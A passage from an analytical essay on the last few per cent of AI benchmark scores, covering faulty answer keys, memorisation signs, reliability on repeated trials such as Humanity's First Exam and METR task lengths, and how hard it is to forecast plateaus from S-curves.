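The same paper describes a check on GLUE in which Nangia and Bowman compared people and models only on questions where all five annotators agreed. This shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the models scored lower than they did on the full test. The models had apparently gained some of their points on unclear questions by learning the annotators' habits.

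If, as Michael argues, the questions that need careful thought are the ones people disagree about, auditors who remove disputed questions will also remove many of the hardest ones. A model's score on the cleaned test may then make the whole task look easier than it is.

Disagreement over word meanings can be wide. At a Danish language technology conference in 2022, researchers gave 25 attendees six questions from WiC, the SuperGLUE task on which all the best models scored about 77%. Most attendees disagreed with the answer key on three. For example, 18 thought that "picture" had the same meaning in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world", but the key treats the meanings as different. Six questions can't establish an error rate for WiC, especially if the researchers chose doubtful ones, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that the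 key limited the models' scores.

Other SuperGLUE answer keys are inconsistent. In one MultiRC passage, an art collector dies at 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct answers for his age at death, and "81" as wrong.

Tedeschi et al. also found that people and models had been tested under different conditions. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions and models answered 3,245. The human score on WiC is an average of individuals' results, whereas most other tasks use a majority vote, which usually gives a higher score. The human participants' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, where models beat people, to $23.75 on other tasks. Tedeschi et al. concluded that there was no real evidence that either people or models were better at these tasks.

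### What a score of 92% can hide

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 60 of which have wrong keys, and a model scores 92%. The model has matched 920 keys, but its true accuracy depends on how many of those keys are wrong.

| Wrong keys matched | Correct answers to the 940 sound questions | Accuracy on sound questions | True accuracy on all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 920 | 97.9% | 92% to 98% |
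| 15 | 905 | 96.3% | 90.5% to 95% |
| 30 | 890 | 94.7% | 89% to 92% |
| 60 | 860 | 91.5% | 86% |

The last column gives ranges because a model that doesn't match a wrong key may have given the right answer or another wrong one. On a yes/no test, the upper figure always applies.

The model's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 86% to 98%. If it never matches a wrong key, 60 of its 80 apparent errors are due to wrong keys, and it has made 20 mistakes on the sound questions. If it matches every wrong key, it has made 80 mistakes on the sound questions, four times as many. The leaderboard score is the same in both cases, so even auditors who know that 6% of the keys are wrong have to rescore the model question by question to find out which case is closer.

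### Scores above the ceiling

A model that always gives the right answer scores 94% on this test. To score 97%, a model must match at least 30 wrong keys. If someone mistakenly copied a key as C instead of B, knowing the subject would not lead a model to C. The model has probably seen the question and its key during training.

Fine-tuned models can also score above the ceiling without having seen the test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that scores 98.8% must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong labels. It could have learned many of them from training documents mislabelled in the same way. The dataset also contains duplicate documents, and removing them lowers accuracy.

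Comparing how often similar models match a benchmark's wrong labels gives a better sign of memorisation than a high score alone. Land and Bikel compared reward models this way, which developers use to grade other models' answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the wrong labels their method had detected, while its peers matched 38%. Its developers had trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may have included test questions. They may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell from the answers which explanation was correct.

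Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in MMLU's professional law and formal logic sections, which they saw as a possible sign of memorisation. The law result has a simpler explanation. Many of the questions don't specify which country's law applies, and a model that answers according to American law will match the key. The formal logic result is stronger evidence of memorisation because many of the keys are wrong.

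## Answering correctly every time: reliability after the average score nears 100%

Correcting the answer key makes the average score more accurate, but no average can show whether a model that answered a question correctly once would do so again. The most defensible version of the last-5% claim today is that average scores get close to 100% quickly, but reliability, meaning a correct answer on every repeat and close variant of a question, comes much later.

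*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google in November 2026, tested reliability directly by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeat of a question and its close variants.

### What repeated trials can show

Suppose a model averages 97% on a test with a perfect answer key. It might have a 3% chance of slipping on every question, or it might always fail the same three questions in every hundred. The average is the same, but the results of asking each question five times are very different:

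| Source of the errors | Right on one try | Right five times in a row | Right at least once in five | Chance that a wrong answer is wrong again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 3% risk on every question | 97% | 86% | nearly 100% | 3% |
| 3 questions in 100, always wrong | 97% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| 6 questions in 100, wrong half the time | 97% | 94% | 99.8% | 50% |

The first row is 0.97^5, which assumes that errors are independent. In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the ordinary score is the average of p over all the questions, and the score for k correct answers in a row is the average of p^k. Raising p to a power changes nothing when p is 0 or 1, so only the questions that the model answers correctly some of the time make the second score lower than the first.

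The easiest way to tell the cases apart is to ask the model again only the questions it got wrong. On a 1,000-question test, that means about 30 questions. On the retry, the model would get about 29 right in the first case, none in the second, and 15 in the third.

Repeating exactly the same question can mislead, however. A model that picks words with little randomness gives nearly the same answer every time, so an error caused by the question's wording looks like a gap in the model's knowledge. Rewording the question slightly can reveal the difference. A wrong answer key also looks like a gap in knowledge, because a model that knows the right answer is marked wrong every time.

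Voting among several answers, as Minerva did, helps only with random slips. Users can learn to avoid the kinds of question a model always fails, but they have to check every answer to catch random slips.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts that made fun of models' elementary mistakes. They used these and other examples to list basic abilities, such as following symbol-manipulation rules, doing simple sums and obeying an instruction to leave something out. They then wrote new questions for each ability. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

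The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models could not search the web or run code.

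OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, the lowest figure among the top five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

The top five's average of 86% happens to match the 86% in the table above, but the exam requires 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were independent, a model at 97% would pass only 61% of families, and Astra would pass 70%. Even a model at 98% would pass only 72%, and all five models beat that.

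Their errors must therefore cluster. At 97.8%, Astra makes about 48 mistakes over four runs of the exam. If those mistakes were independent, they would spoil about 41 families, but Astra failed the equivalent of only about 10. In those families, it was wrong roughly three times in ten. It could reach that rate by always missing one question in each family or by occasionally missing each of the four. Results for each question would show which is closer to the truth.

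Kelly and colleagues report that the top five models solved every family at least once. The weakest model solved about 99% of the families at least once, although it passed fewer than a fifth. The best and worst models on this exam therefore differ almost entirely in consistency. This fits nostalgebraist's view that better models mostly do more reliably what weaker models can already do some of the time. Solving a family at least once is a generous standard, though, because a model with several tries can guess an answer that is a small number, such as a count of coffee mugs.

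These results support the claim that reliability trails the average score. They don't yet show how long reliability takes to catch up, because the exam has existed only since late November 2026. They also give little support to the capability version, at least for the top models, which usually answered correctly even in the families they failed.

#### Pictures and text

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

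The exam has more questions with pictures than without, 316 to 228, which explains part of this, but the error rate was also at least about twice as high on the picture questions. If a model that scores 97% overall made mistakes in the same proportions, it would get about 4% of the picture questions and at most 2% of the text questions wrong. These are rough estimates because the best models may have a different mix of errors.

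For a claim about language benchmarks, the text questions matter more than the visual ones, because a model that miscounts mugs in a photograph may still understand the question. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before answering helped far more on text and symbolic questions than on visual ones. The text errors therefore look more like slips that extra computation can remove, while the visual errors are more likely to come from a missing ability.

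Another recent test also suggests that inspecting images more often doesn't guarantee interpreting them more accurately. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks that required interpreting scientific images, three times each, with tools for inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored only 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

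Gemini 4 Carbon led that test, answering 103 tasks correctly on all three attempts. Artificial Analysis found that models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were more consistent. Since the best score was only 64%, inconsistency is evidently a problem well before models reach the last 5%. Reliability seems to improve as scores rise, rather than in a separate final stage.

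Models have caught up with a small group of people on SimpleBench, a text-only set of more than 200 multiple-choice trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench website used to state that these people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since struck out that sentence. The leaderboard averages each model's score over five runs, so a model can do well without answering the same questions correctly every time.

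#### How the choice of questions affects the score

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd for such a capable model. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how models do on easy questions in general, where they would presumably do better.

The filter was fairly mild, since one wrong answer in 20 tries was enough to make a question eligible for the exam. If all five models answered a question correctly 99% of the time, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer in the 20 tries. So some of the questions probably got in by chance and are no harder than ordinary ones.

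The five models dated from June 2026 or earlier and did not include Astra, so the filter alone does not explain Astra's failures. But the filter may have affected the ranking, because two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, whose newer models took the top two places on a single try. Similarly, RoBERTa lost its lead over XLNet on ANLI questions that were chosen because RoBERTa had failed them.

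The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that the researchers kept an original question only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. Faisal also reports that, even after this filtering, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' 96% to 98%. That average implies that on more than a third of the original questions, one of the four raters was wrong.

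People's errors may be mostly careless ones that they would correct if asked to look again. But the human figure is for one attempt, and the 86% is for 16 correct answers in a row, so comparing the two would be unfair to the models.

### How much accuracy is enough?

Whether this reliability matters depends on what people use the models for. Julian Michael and Lukas Finnveden argued about this in 2020, after Finnveden published the GPT-3 forecast.

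Michael thought useful automation might need accuracy very close to the ceiling, especially where a model is connected to ordinary software. Programs rely on each other to behave exactly as specified, so a small error in one can have large effects elsewhere. For example, a customer-service system may have to look up records, take actions and ask for clarification at every turn of a conversation, and each step builds on the earlier ones.

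Finnveden accepted that the last 0.01% could matter in such systems and in driverless cars, but thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be fine for many other tasks. Someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong order about once a year (three or four times a year at 1%, and once in nearly three years at 0.1%). A person can read important emails before an assistant sends them, and a research assistant that finds 99% of the relevant papers is very useful. Finnveden also noted that people already use translation programs and spell checkers that are right less than 99% of the time.

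Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone can easily catch a mistake before it causes another. If a customer-service call takes 20 actions and the model gets each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, 18% of calls contain a mistake. At 99.9%, 2% do. Finnveden's range therefore runs from a mistake in almost one call in five to a rate that most companies could probably accept.

These figures assume independent errors, but on Humanity's First Exam the errors clustered. A model should therefore succeed more often than calculated on a long task that avoids its weak spots, but it could fail most of the time on a short task that depends on counting objects in pictures.

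Michael and Finnveden also disagreed about how benchmark scores translate to ordinary use. Finnveden guessed that 90% on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in everyday conversation, because benchmark questions are unusually difficult and ambiguous. Michael replied that researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to use and likely to show steady progress. He said that within five minutes of playing with models that scored high on MNLI, people found them "completely broken" on seemingly easy examples.

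Michael was describing fine-tuned models, while Finnveden expected few-shot models to generalize better to new tasks. Humanity's First Exam gives some support to both. The best models got about 97% of its questions right without being fine-tuned on them, which fits Finnveden's expectation. But Kelly and colleagues also found easy questions that leading models sometimes failed.

Both agreed that high benchmark scores would not be enough to automate whole jobs. In Michael's example, a journalist also has to decide what is newsworthy, win the trust of sources and take responsibility for the result. Short questions would not test these parts of the job, even if a model answered them correctly every time.

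### How long a task agents can finish reliably

Tests of longer tasks come closer to what Michael had in mind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, models that can act on a computer over many steps. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time people needed. The 50% length is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% length is the human time at which it is 80%.

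In March 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% length at about an hour and its 80% length at about 15 minutes. Across the models it had tested, the 80% length was typically about a fifth of the 50% length, and both had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On that record, the 80% length trailed the 50% length by a fixed delay of about 16 months, because a factor of five is a little over two doublings.

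The curve METR fits explains why the two lengths can grow together:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% length is h divided by 4^(1/β), so the two lengths grow at the same rate if β stays constant. If β falls, the 80% length grows more slowly than the 50% length.

β did differ between two models from November 2025. METR estimated a 50% length of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% length of 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, close to the usual factor of five. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes and only 27 minutes, a factor of nearly eleven. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and these models, the best 50% length grew almost fivefold while the best 80% length about doubled.

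METR attributed Opus 4.5's wide gap to unusual success on the longer tasks, although the gap looks like the lag that the reliability form of the claim predicts. A model that starts finishing some five-hour tasks gets a flatter curve even if it does no worse on half-hour ones. The estimates also became very uncertain as fewer tasks remained that agents couldn't do. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. The two lengths grew at about the same rate up to early 2025, and the later figures are too uncertain to establish that they have permanently diverged.

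Finnveden's error rates are much stricter than METR's 80%. If the usual factor of five held and the curve kept its shape, an agent with a 50% length of ten hours would have these other lengths:

| Success rate | Task length for a person |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

Each further nine of reliability shortens the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of about 15, or roughly four doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, agents would gain one more nine on tasks of the same length in a little over two years. That matches Karpathy's version of the march of nines, in which each nine takes the same amount of work.

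The bottom rows are well beyond what METR's tasks can test, and they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If agents had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the 99% length would be nearly 9 minutes instead of 3. A few broken tasks would also keep even a perfect agent from reaching 99%.

An agent with an 80% success rate could complete each task four times out of five, or it could complete four-fifths of the tasks on every attempt and always fail the rest. A company that wants an agent to do one particular job every day would have to run that job many times to find out how often the agent succeeds at it.

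## Forecasting a plateau from a benchmark curve

Anyone predicting whether models will stall in the last few per cent of a benchmark usually has only much lower scores to go on. Even if progress is perfectly smooth, those scores are compatible with curves that level off at very different points.

### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose the scores on two benchmarks follow S-curves of this form:

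score = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, t is the time in years, and m is the midpoint, when the score reaches half of K. Both benchmarks have r = 0.8. One has K = 100 and m = 5, and the other has K = 70 and m = 4.55.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
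| 5 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| 6 | 69.0 | 53.3 |
| 8 | 91.7 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 69.1 |

After three years the curves differ by only 1.1 points, though they end up 30 points apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 16% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a forecaster couldn't tell which curve the models were on.

When t is well below m, the 1 in the formula's denominator hardly matters, so the score is roughly K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). The ceiling and the midpoint then affect the score only through the product K × e^(−rm), which is 1.83 for one curve and 1.84 for the other. A lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint therefore gives almost the same early scores. A ceiling of 50 with a midpoint at t = 4.13 would also give almost the same early scores.

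The curves separate clearly only once growth slows. They are nine points apart by year 5, but by then the lower one has already passed its midpoint.

The problem is worse for the last 5% because the possible ceilings are so close together. If I match the early scores of two curves with ceilings of 100 and 95, they reach 50.0 and 48.7 in year 5 and 83.2 and 79.7 in year 7. Real models' scores are often further from any smooth curve than these two curves are from each other. A forecaster who also has to estimate the growth rate, or who allows for the breaks in Caballero's formula, can fit the same scores in even more ways.

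An independent estimate of the ceiling would improve a plateau forecast more than extra early scores would. Finnveden chose the maximum for each GPT-3 test before fitting any curves, and auditors can estimate a benchmark's maximum by checking its answer key. But a poor estimate makes the forecast worse.

### How accurate tested forecasts have been

Researchers test a forecasting method by hiding some known scores and predicting them from the rest. Owen (2024) did this with S-curves that relate scores to training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that models with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach after further training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) predicted performance at the end of a training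 run from its early stages. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) predicted the scores of large models from those of smaller models that had received hints.

| Study | What it predicts | How far ahead | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owen | Average score on BIG-Bench Hard | 10 times the compute | 6 points on average |
| Owen | Score on a single BIG-Bench task | 10 times the compute | 18 points on average |
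| Zhang and colleagues | Score that 98% of models with a given compute stay below | The next three months, at the same levels of compute | On four of six tests, 96% to 100% of models stayed below it |
| Patel and colleagues | Final score of one training run | 18 times as much training | 2.4 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Score of the largest model in a family | 1,000 times the compute in the main test | 4.3 points (median over all families) |

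These are useful results for a developer planning a training run, but they leave the last 5% almost untested.

#### Extrapolating from compute

Owen's method resembles Finnveden's, with each model's loss expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. A forecasting error of six points is small in the middle of a benchmark but large near the top. A forecast score of 90% that could be six points off in either direction covers error rates from 4% to 16%, and a model with a 16% error rate would have to remove three-quarters of its mistakes to reach 4%.

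Single tasks are harder to predict than an average over many tasks because some improve suddenly, and averaging smooths out the jumps. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an earlier account of the back-tests, reports errors below 10% on more than half of the single tasks but much larger errors on some others. The method also couldn't predict steep rises far ahead when it had only low scores to work from.

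At the time, Epoch AI expected models to pass 80% on BIG-Bench, its figure for human performance, at about 6 × 10^25 operations of compute. Models had not yet reached that point, so the back-tests could only cover lower scores.

Zhang and colleagues fit each curve so that 98% of models score below it, then check whether about 98% of the next quarter's models do too. On four of the six tests, the share was within two percentage points of the target. This small error is in the share of models below the curve, not in a predicted score. They checked only levels of compute that appeared in both quarters, so they didn't test whether the curve extends to larger models.

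Knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. Averaged over the six tests, the share of models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. At 10^24 operations, the curves reached 83% on a test of following instructions and between 42% and 70% on the other five. Zhang and colleagues thought these were the best scores a developer could realistically expect at that compute, and all of them are well below 95%.

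#### Measuring progress before the score moves

The other two methods measure signs of progress that a plain score doesn't show. Patel and colleagues give a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. If the solution reads "the train travels 120 miles in two hours, so its speed is 60", one measure is whether "60" is among the model's five most likely next tokens. A model may predict the solution's tokens well long before it can solve the problem unaided.

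They calculated 80 such measures and chose one for each test by checking how well it extrapolated within the early part of training. They used results from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice tests. Forecasts from loss were off by 5.9 points on average and forecasts from compute by 5.5, both more than twice the new method's error.

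The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Its main advantage was avoiding very large errors. Its worst miss was 6.9 points, compared with 13.1 for loss and 12.9 for compute. Patel and colleagues caution that they tested this kind of forecast on only one model design at one size. A basic 7-billion-parameter model is probably also some way below the ceiling on most of these tests.

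Van Adrichem and colleagues make the questions easier so that even weak models get some of them right. For example, they put a worked solution in the prompt with a random share of its words hidden. They then fit one formula to both the compute and the amount of help:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is the score of models too weak to make progress. Extra help and extra compute both add to the number inside σ, so they have the same kind of effect in this formula. To forecast an ordinary score, the researchers set H to zero.

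Using hints can prevent large forecasting errors. The two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family scored near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. An ordinary S-curve fitted to those scores predicted nearly 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%. The near-zero scores had left the curve almost unconstrained, as in the example of the two ceilings. With hints, the forecast was off by three points.

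The largest test used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations. Their forecast was within three points of the true score, while the standard method missed by 13. But the true score was only 25.9%, so the test covered only the early part of the curve's rise.

The fitted upper limit, A, doesn't show GSM8K's ceiling either. In that test, a stronger "teacher" model that had seen the solution influenced each token the smaller model produced. With enough of this help, every model scored about as well as the teacher. A therefore reflects how good the teacher was, and a larger model without help might end up above or below it.

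The forecast also needed repeated training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one run at each level of compute, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Few outsiders have several separately trained copies of a leading model to average over.

### The price of lower error rates

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made the most pessimistic forecast of this kind in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They gathered 1,058 papers, measured how error rates had fallen as researchers used more computing power, and calculated what much lower error rates would cost. If taken literally, their projections would strongly support the cost version of the last-5% claim.

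They fitted the data in two ways, one with compute following a power law and the other with compute rising exponentially as the error falls. The costs below are in dollars for hardware available in 2020.

| Test | Error in 2020 | Target | Cost under the power law | Cost under the exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 2% | 10^7 | 10^15 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 1% | 10^10 | 10^32 |
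| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 2% | 10^35 | 10^74 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 1% | 10^53 | 10^173 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 54.4% | 30% | 10^15 | 10^22 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 54.4% | 10% | 10^35 | 10^100 |

CoNLL 2003 tests whether a model can mark the names of people, places and organisations in text, and WMT 2014 tests translation. The two curves fit the past data about equally well, but one puts the cost of reaching a 1% error rate on SQuAD at $10 billion and the other at $10^32. Past scores were no more useful for choosing between these curves than the early scores were for choosing between the two ceilings.

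The power law for SQuAD has an exponent of 7.7, so halving the error takes about 200 times (2^7.7) as much compute. For CoNLL and WMT the exponent is around 50, so it takes about 10^15 times as much. An exponent that large is reason to doubt the curve, because a power law that assumes zero error is possible will give an absurd estimate of the compute needed if part of the error can't be removed.

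That probably happened here, at least in part. Vendrow and colleagues' audit of the later SQuAD 2.0 found faults in 90 of 250 questions, so an error rate of 1% seems a doubtful target. The translation figure of 54.4% appears to be 100 minus a BLEU score of 45.6. BLEU measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match a reference translation, and a good translator may choose different words. A score of 90 would mean nearly copying the reference, which isn't a sensible goal even for a perfect translator.

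Developers of general-purpose language models have mostly reported other tests since then, so it is hard to check the targets against later scores or to say what reaching them would have required. The power law predicted a 2% error rate on SQuAD at roughly 10^24 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 20 times that in 2023, though doing well on SQuAD was not the goal of its training. The 1% target would take about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4 used.

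Costs also depend on methods, as Thompson and colleagues recognised. They estimated that three years of better algorithms for image recognition had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If language had progressed at that rate, a target projected in 2020 to cost $10 billion would cost about $100 million by 2026, even without cheaper hardware. This is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly a projection that assumes fixed methods can become outdated.

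They didn't expect anyone to pay the prices in their table. They concluded that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or accept that progress would stall. Later progress on other language tests fits the first possibility better, though developers also spent far more on computing. The paper is good evidence that the methods of 2020 were expensive to improve, but much weaker evidence about how hard the last few per cent of a benchmark are for later methods.

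### Saturation, stagnation and changes of method

Once scores have flattened, a forecaster can use Akhtar and colleagues' distinction between saturated and stagnated benchmarks to help judge whether the plateau will last. A saturated benchmark has little room left for improvement, while scores on a stagnated one, where the top models are bunched well below the ceiling, may start rising again.

Their index measures how closely the top five models are bunched together:

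index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap equals its standard error, the index is 0.37. The study treats a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of its 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that threshold, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

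On MATH-500, the 500-question sample of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for a saturation index of 0.92. The top five on LiveBench, a set of regularly updated questions, were also about one point apart, but they scored around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench result stagnation, yet its saturation index was 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500.

This happens because the index has no separate measure of how close the scores are to the ceiling. Using the best score so far as the ceiling puts the best model there by definition. I therefore read the 29 as a count of benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, not of benchmarks that models have nearly finished.

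#### Which benchmarks last longer

Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks: 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the previous two years. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. In an analysis that considered many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index for the same gap.

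Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, which fits the experience with GPQA. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the study were older on average, which makes the comparison less certain. The researchers also found no clear benefit from keeping the questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

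One of their examples of an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But in November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version. Expert curation can delay saturation, but the delay may be short.

#### How a stalled score starts rising again

A change of method can end a plateau, as it did on the hardest problems in MATH. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a developer could expect from a model with 13 billion parameters. Over the period their data covered, this score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does.

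A forecaster who had looked only at early models of that size could reasonably have concluded that small models couldn't do this kind of mathematics. Model size didn't change, so the limit must have come from something else, such as the training data or how developers trained models to reason. On MMLU-Pro, larger models kept a clear advantage, perhaps because small models have less room for facts.

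In other cases, the test has to change. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, reject programs that work correctly. A better model won't pass such a task unless it happens to write the program the checker expects. Forecasters should therefore look at the questions that all the leading models miss before predicting a long plateau. If the questions are fair and the reference answers are right, a new method may help. Otherwise, the plateau will probably last until someone repairs the test.

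### Does a rising trend have to flatten soon?

Unlike a benchmark score, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete has no known maximum, so anyone forecasting a plateau in it has to estimate the ceiling from the curve alone.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025.

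The result depended heavily on the measure of error. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the task lengths, so a twofold error mattered equally for early and late models. The new S-curve minimised squared errors in the lengths themselves. This gives a model that manages two-hour tasks far more influence than one that manages tasks of a few seconds, so the last few models largely determine where the curve bends.

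The curve soon turned out to be wrong. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when growth starts to slow. The latest model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, had a 50% length of only 2 hours 42 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above five and a half hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, even the bottom of METR's wide range was 6 hours. The paper also left out Claude Opus 4.5, another model from November 2025, which had a much longer 50% length than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

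#### Alexander's argument

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander lists this forecast first among three mistaken predictions of a plateau. The other two are United Nations projections that repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off and energy forecasts that repeatedly expected solar power growth to slow. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but argues that this doesn't show when, so a forecaster who expects it to happen now needs a reason.

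The best reason to forecast a plateau would be an understanding of what drives the trend. An engineer who knows how jet engines work can estimate an aircraft's top speed, and an epidemiologist can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. For AI, a forecaster would have to consider at least the growth of data centres and the pace of algorithmic improvement.

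Without such a model, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as the default: expect a trend to last about as long as it already has, because we probably aren't looking at it right at the end. For example, a geyser is likely to erupt within the hour if a sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, but not if the sign says 100,000 years ago.

Under the rule, if a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another s years is s / (T + s). Alexander dates rapid progress through scaling from 2019, seven years before the essay. That gives a one in eight chance that the trend ends within a year, a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two, and a 50% chance that it lasts at least another seven, so the rule doesn't confidently forecast continued growth.

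#### Replies to the argument

The answer depends on which trend we choose. Ge and colleagues offer a second model in which overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in reasoning. Progress can then look exponential for a long time because a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason in September 2024, 20 months before Alexander's essay. If we apply Lindy's law to reasoning training instead, the chance that its growth ends within two years is about 55%.

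Alexander could reply that researchers have kept finding new technologies, so the longer trend matters more. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this record but say there is no guarantee it will continue. This seems to me the main disagreement, and fitting another curve won't settle it. Useful evidence would show how often researchers find methods as important as reasoning training, and whether such methods are becoming harder to find.

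Their two-part model did not fail as quickly as the single S-curve. It put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, so a slowdown should have become visible only after that. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so the chart can't show whether the slowdown happened. Ge and colleagues had also said that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. Alexander's criticism of the single curve is fair, but it is too harsh for the paper as a whole.

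Another objection is that a list of wrongly predicted plateaus leaves out the forecasts that missed a real one. Benchmark forecasters have made both mistakes. Metaculus users expected SuperGLUE scores to keep rising when they were about to stall, while the forecasters Steinhardt hired expected slow progress on MATH shortly before the score jumped. The airspeed record, Alexander's own example, rose through several generations of engines and then stopped, which shows that a long run of new technologies can end.

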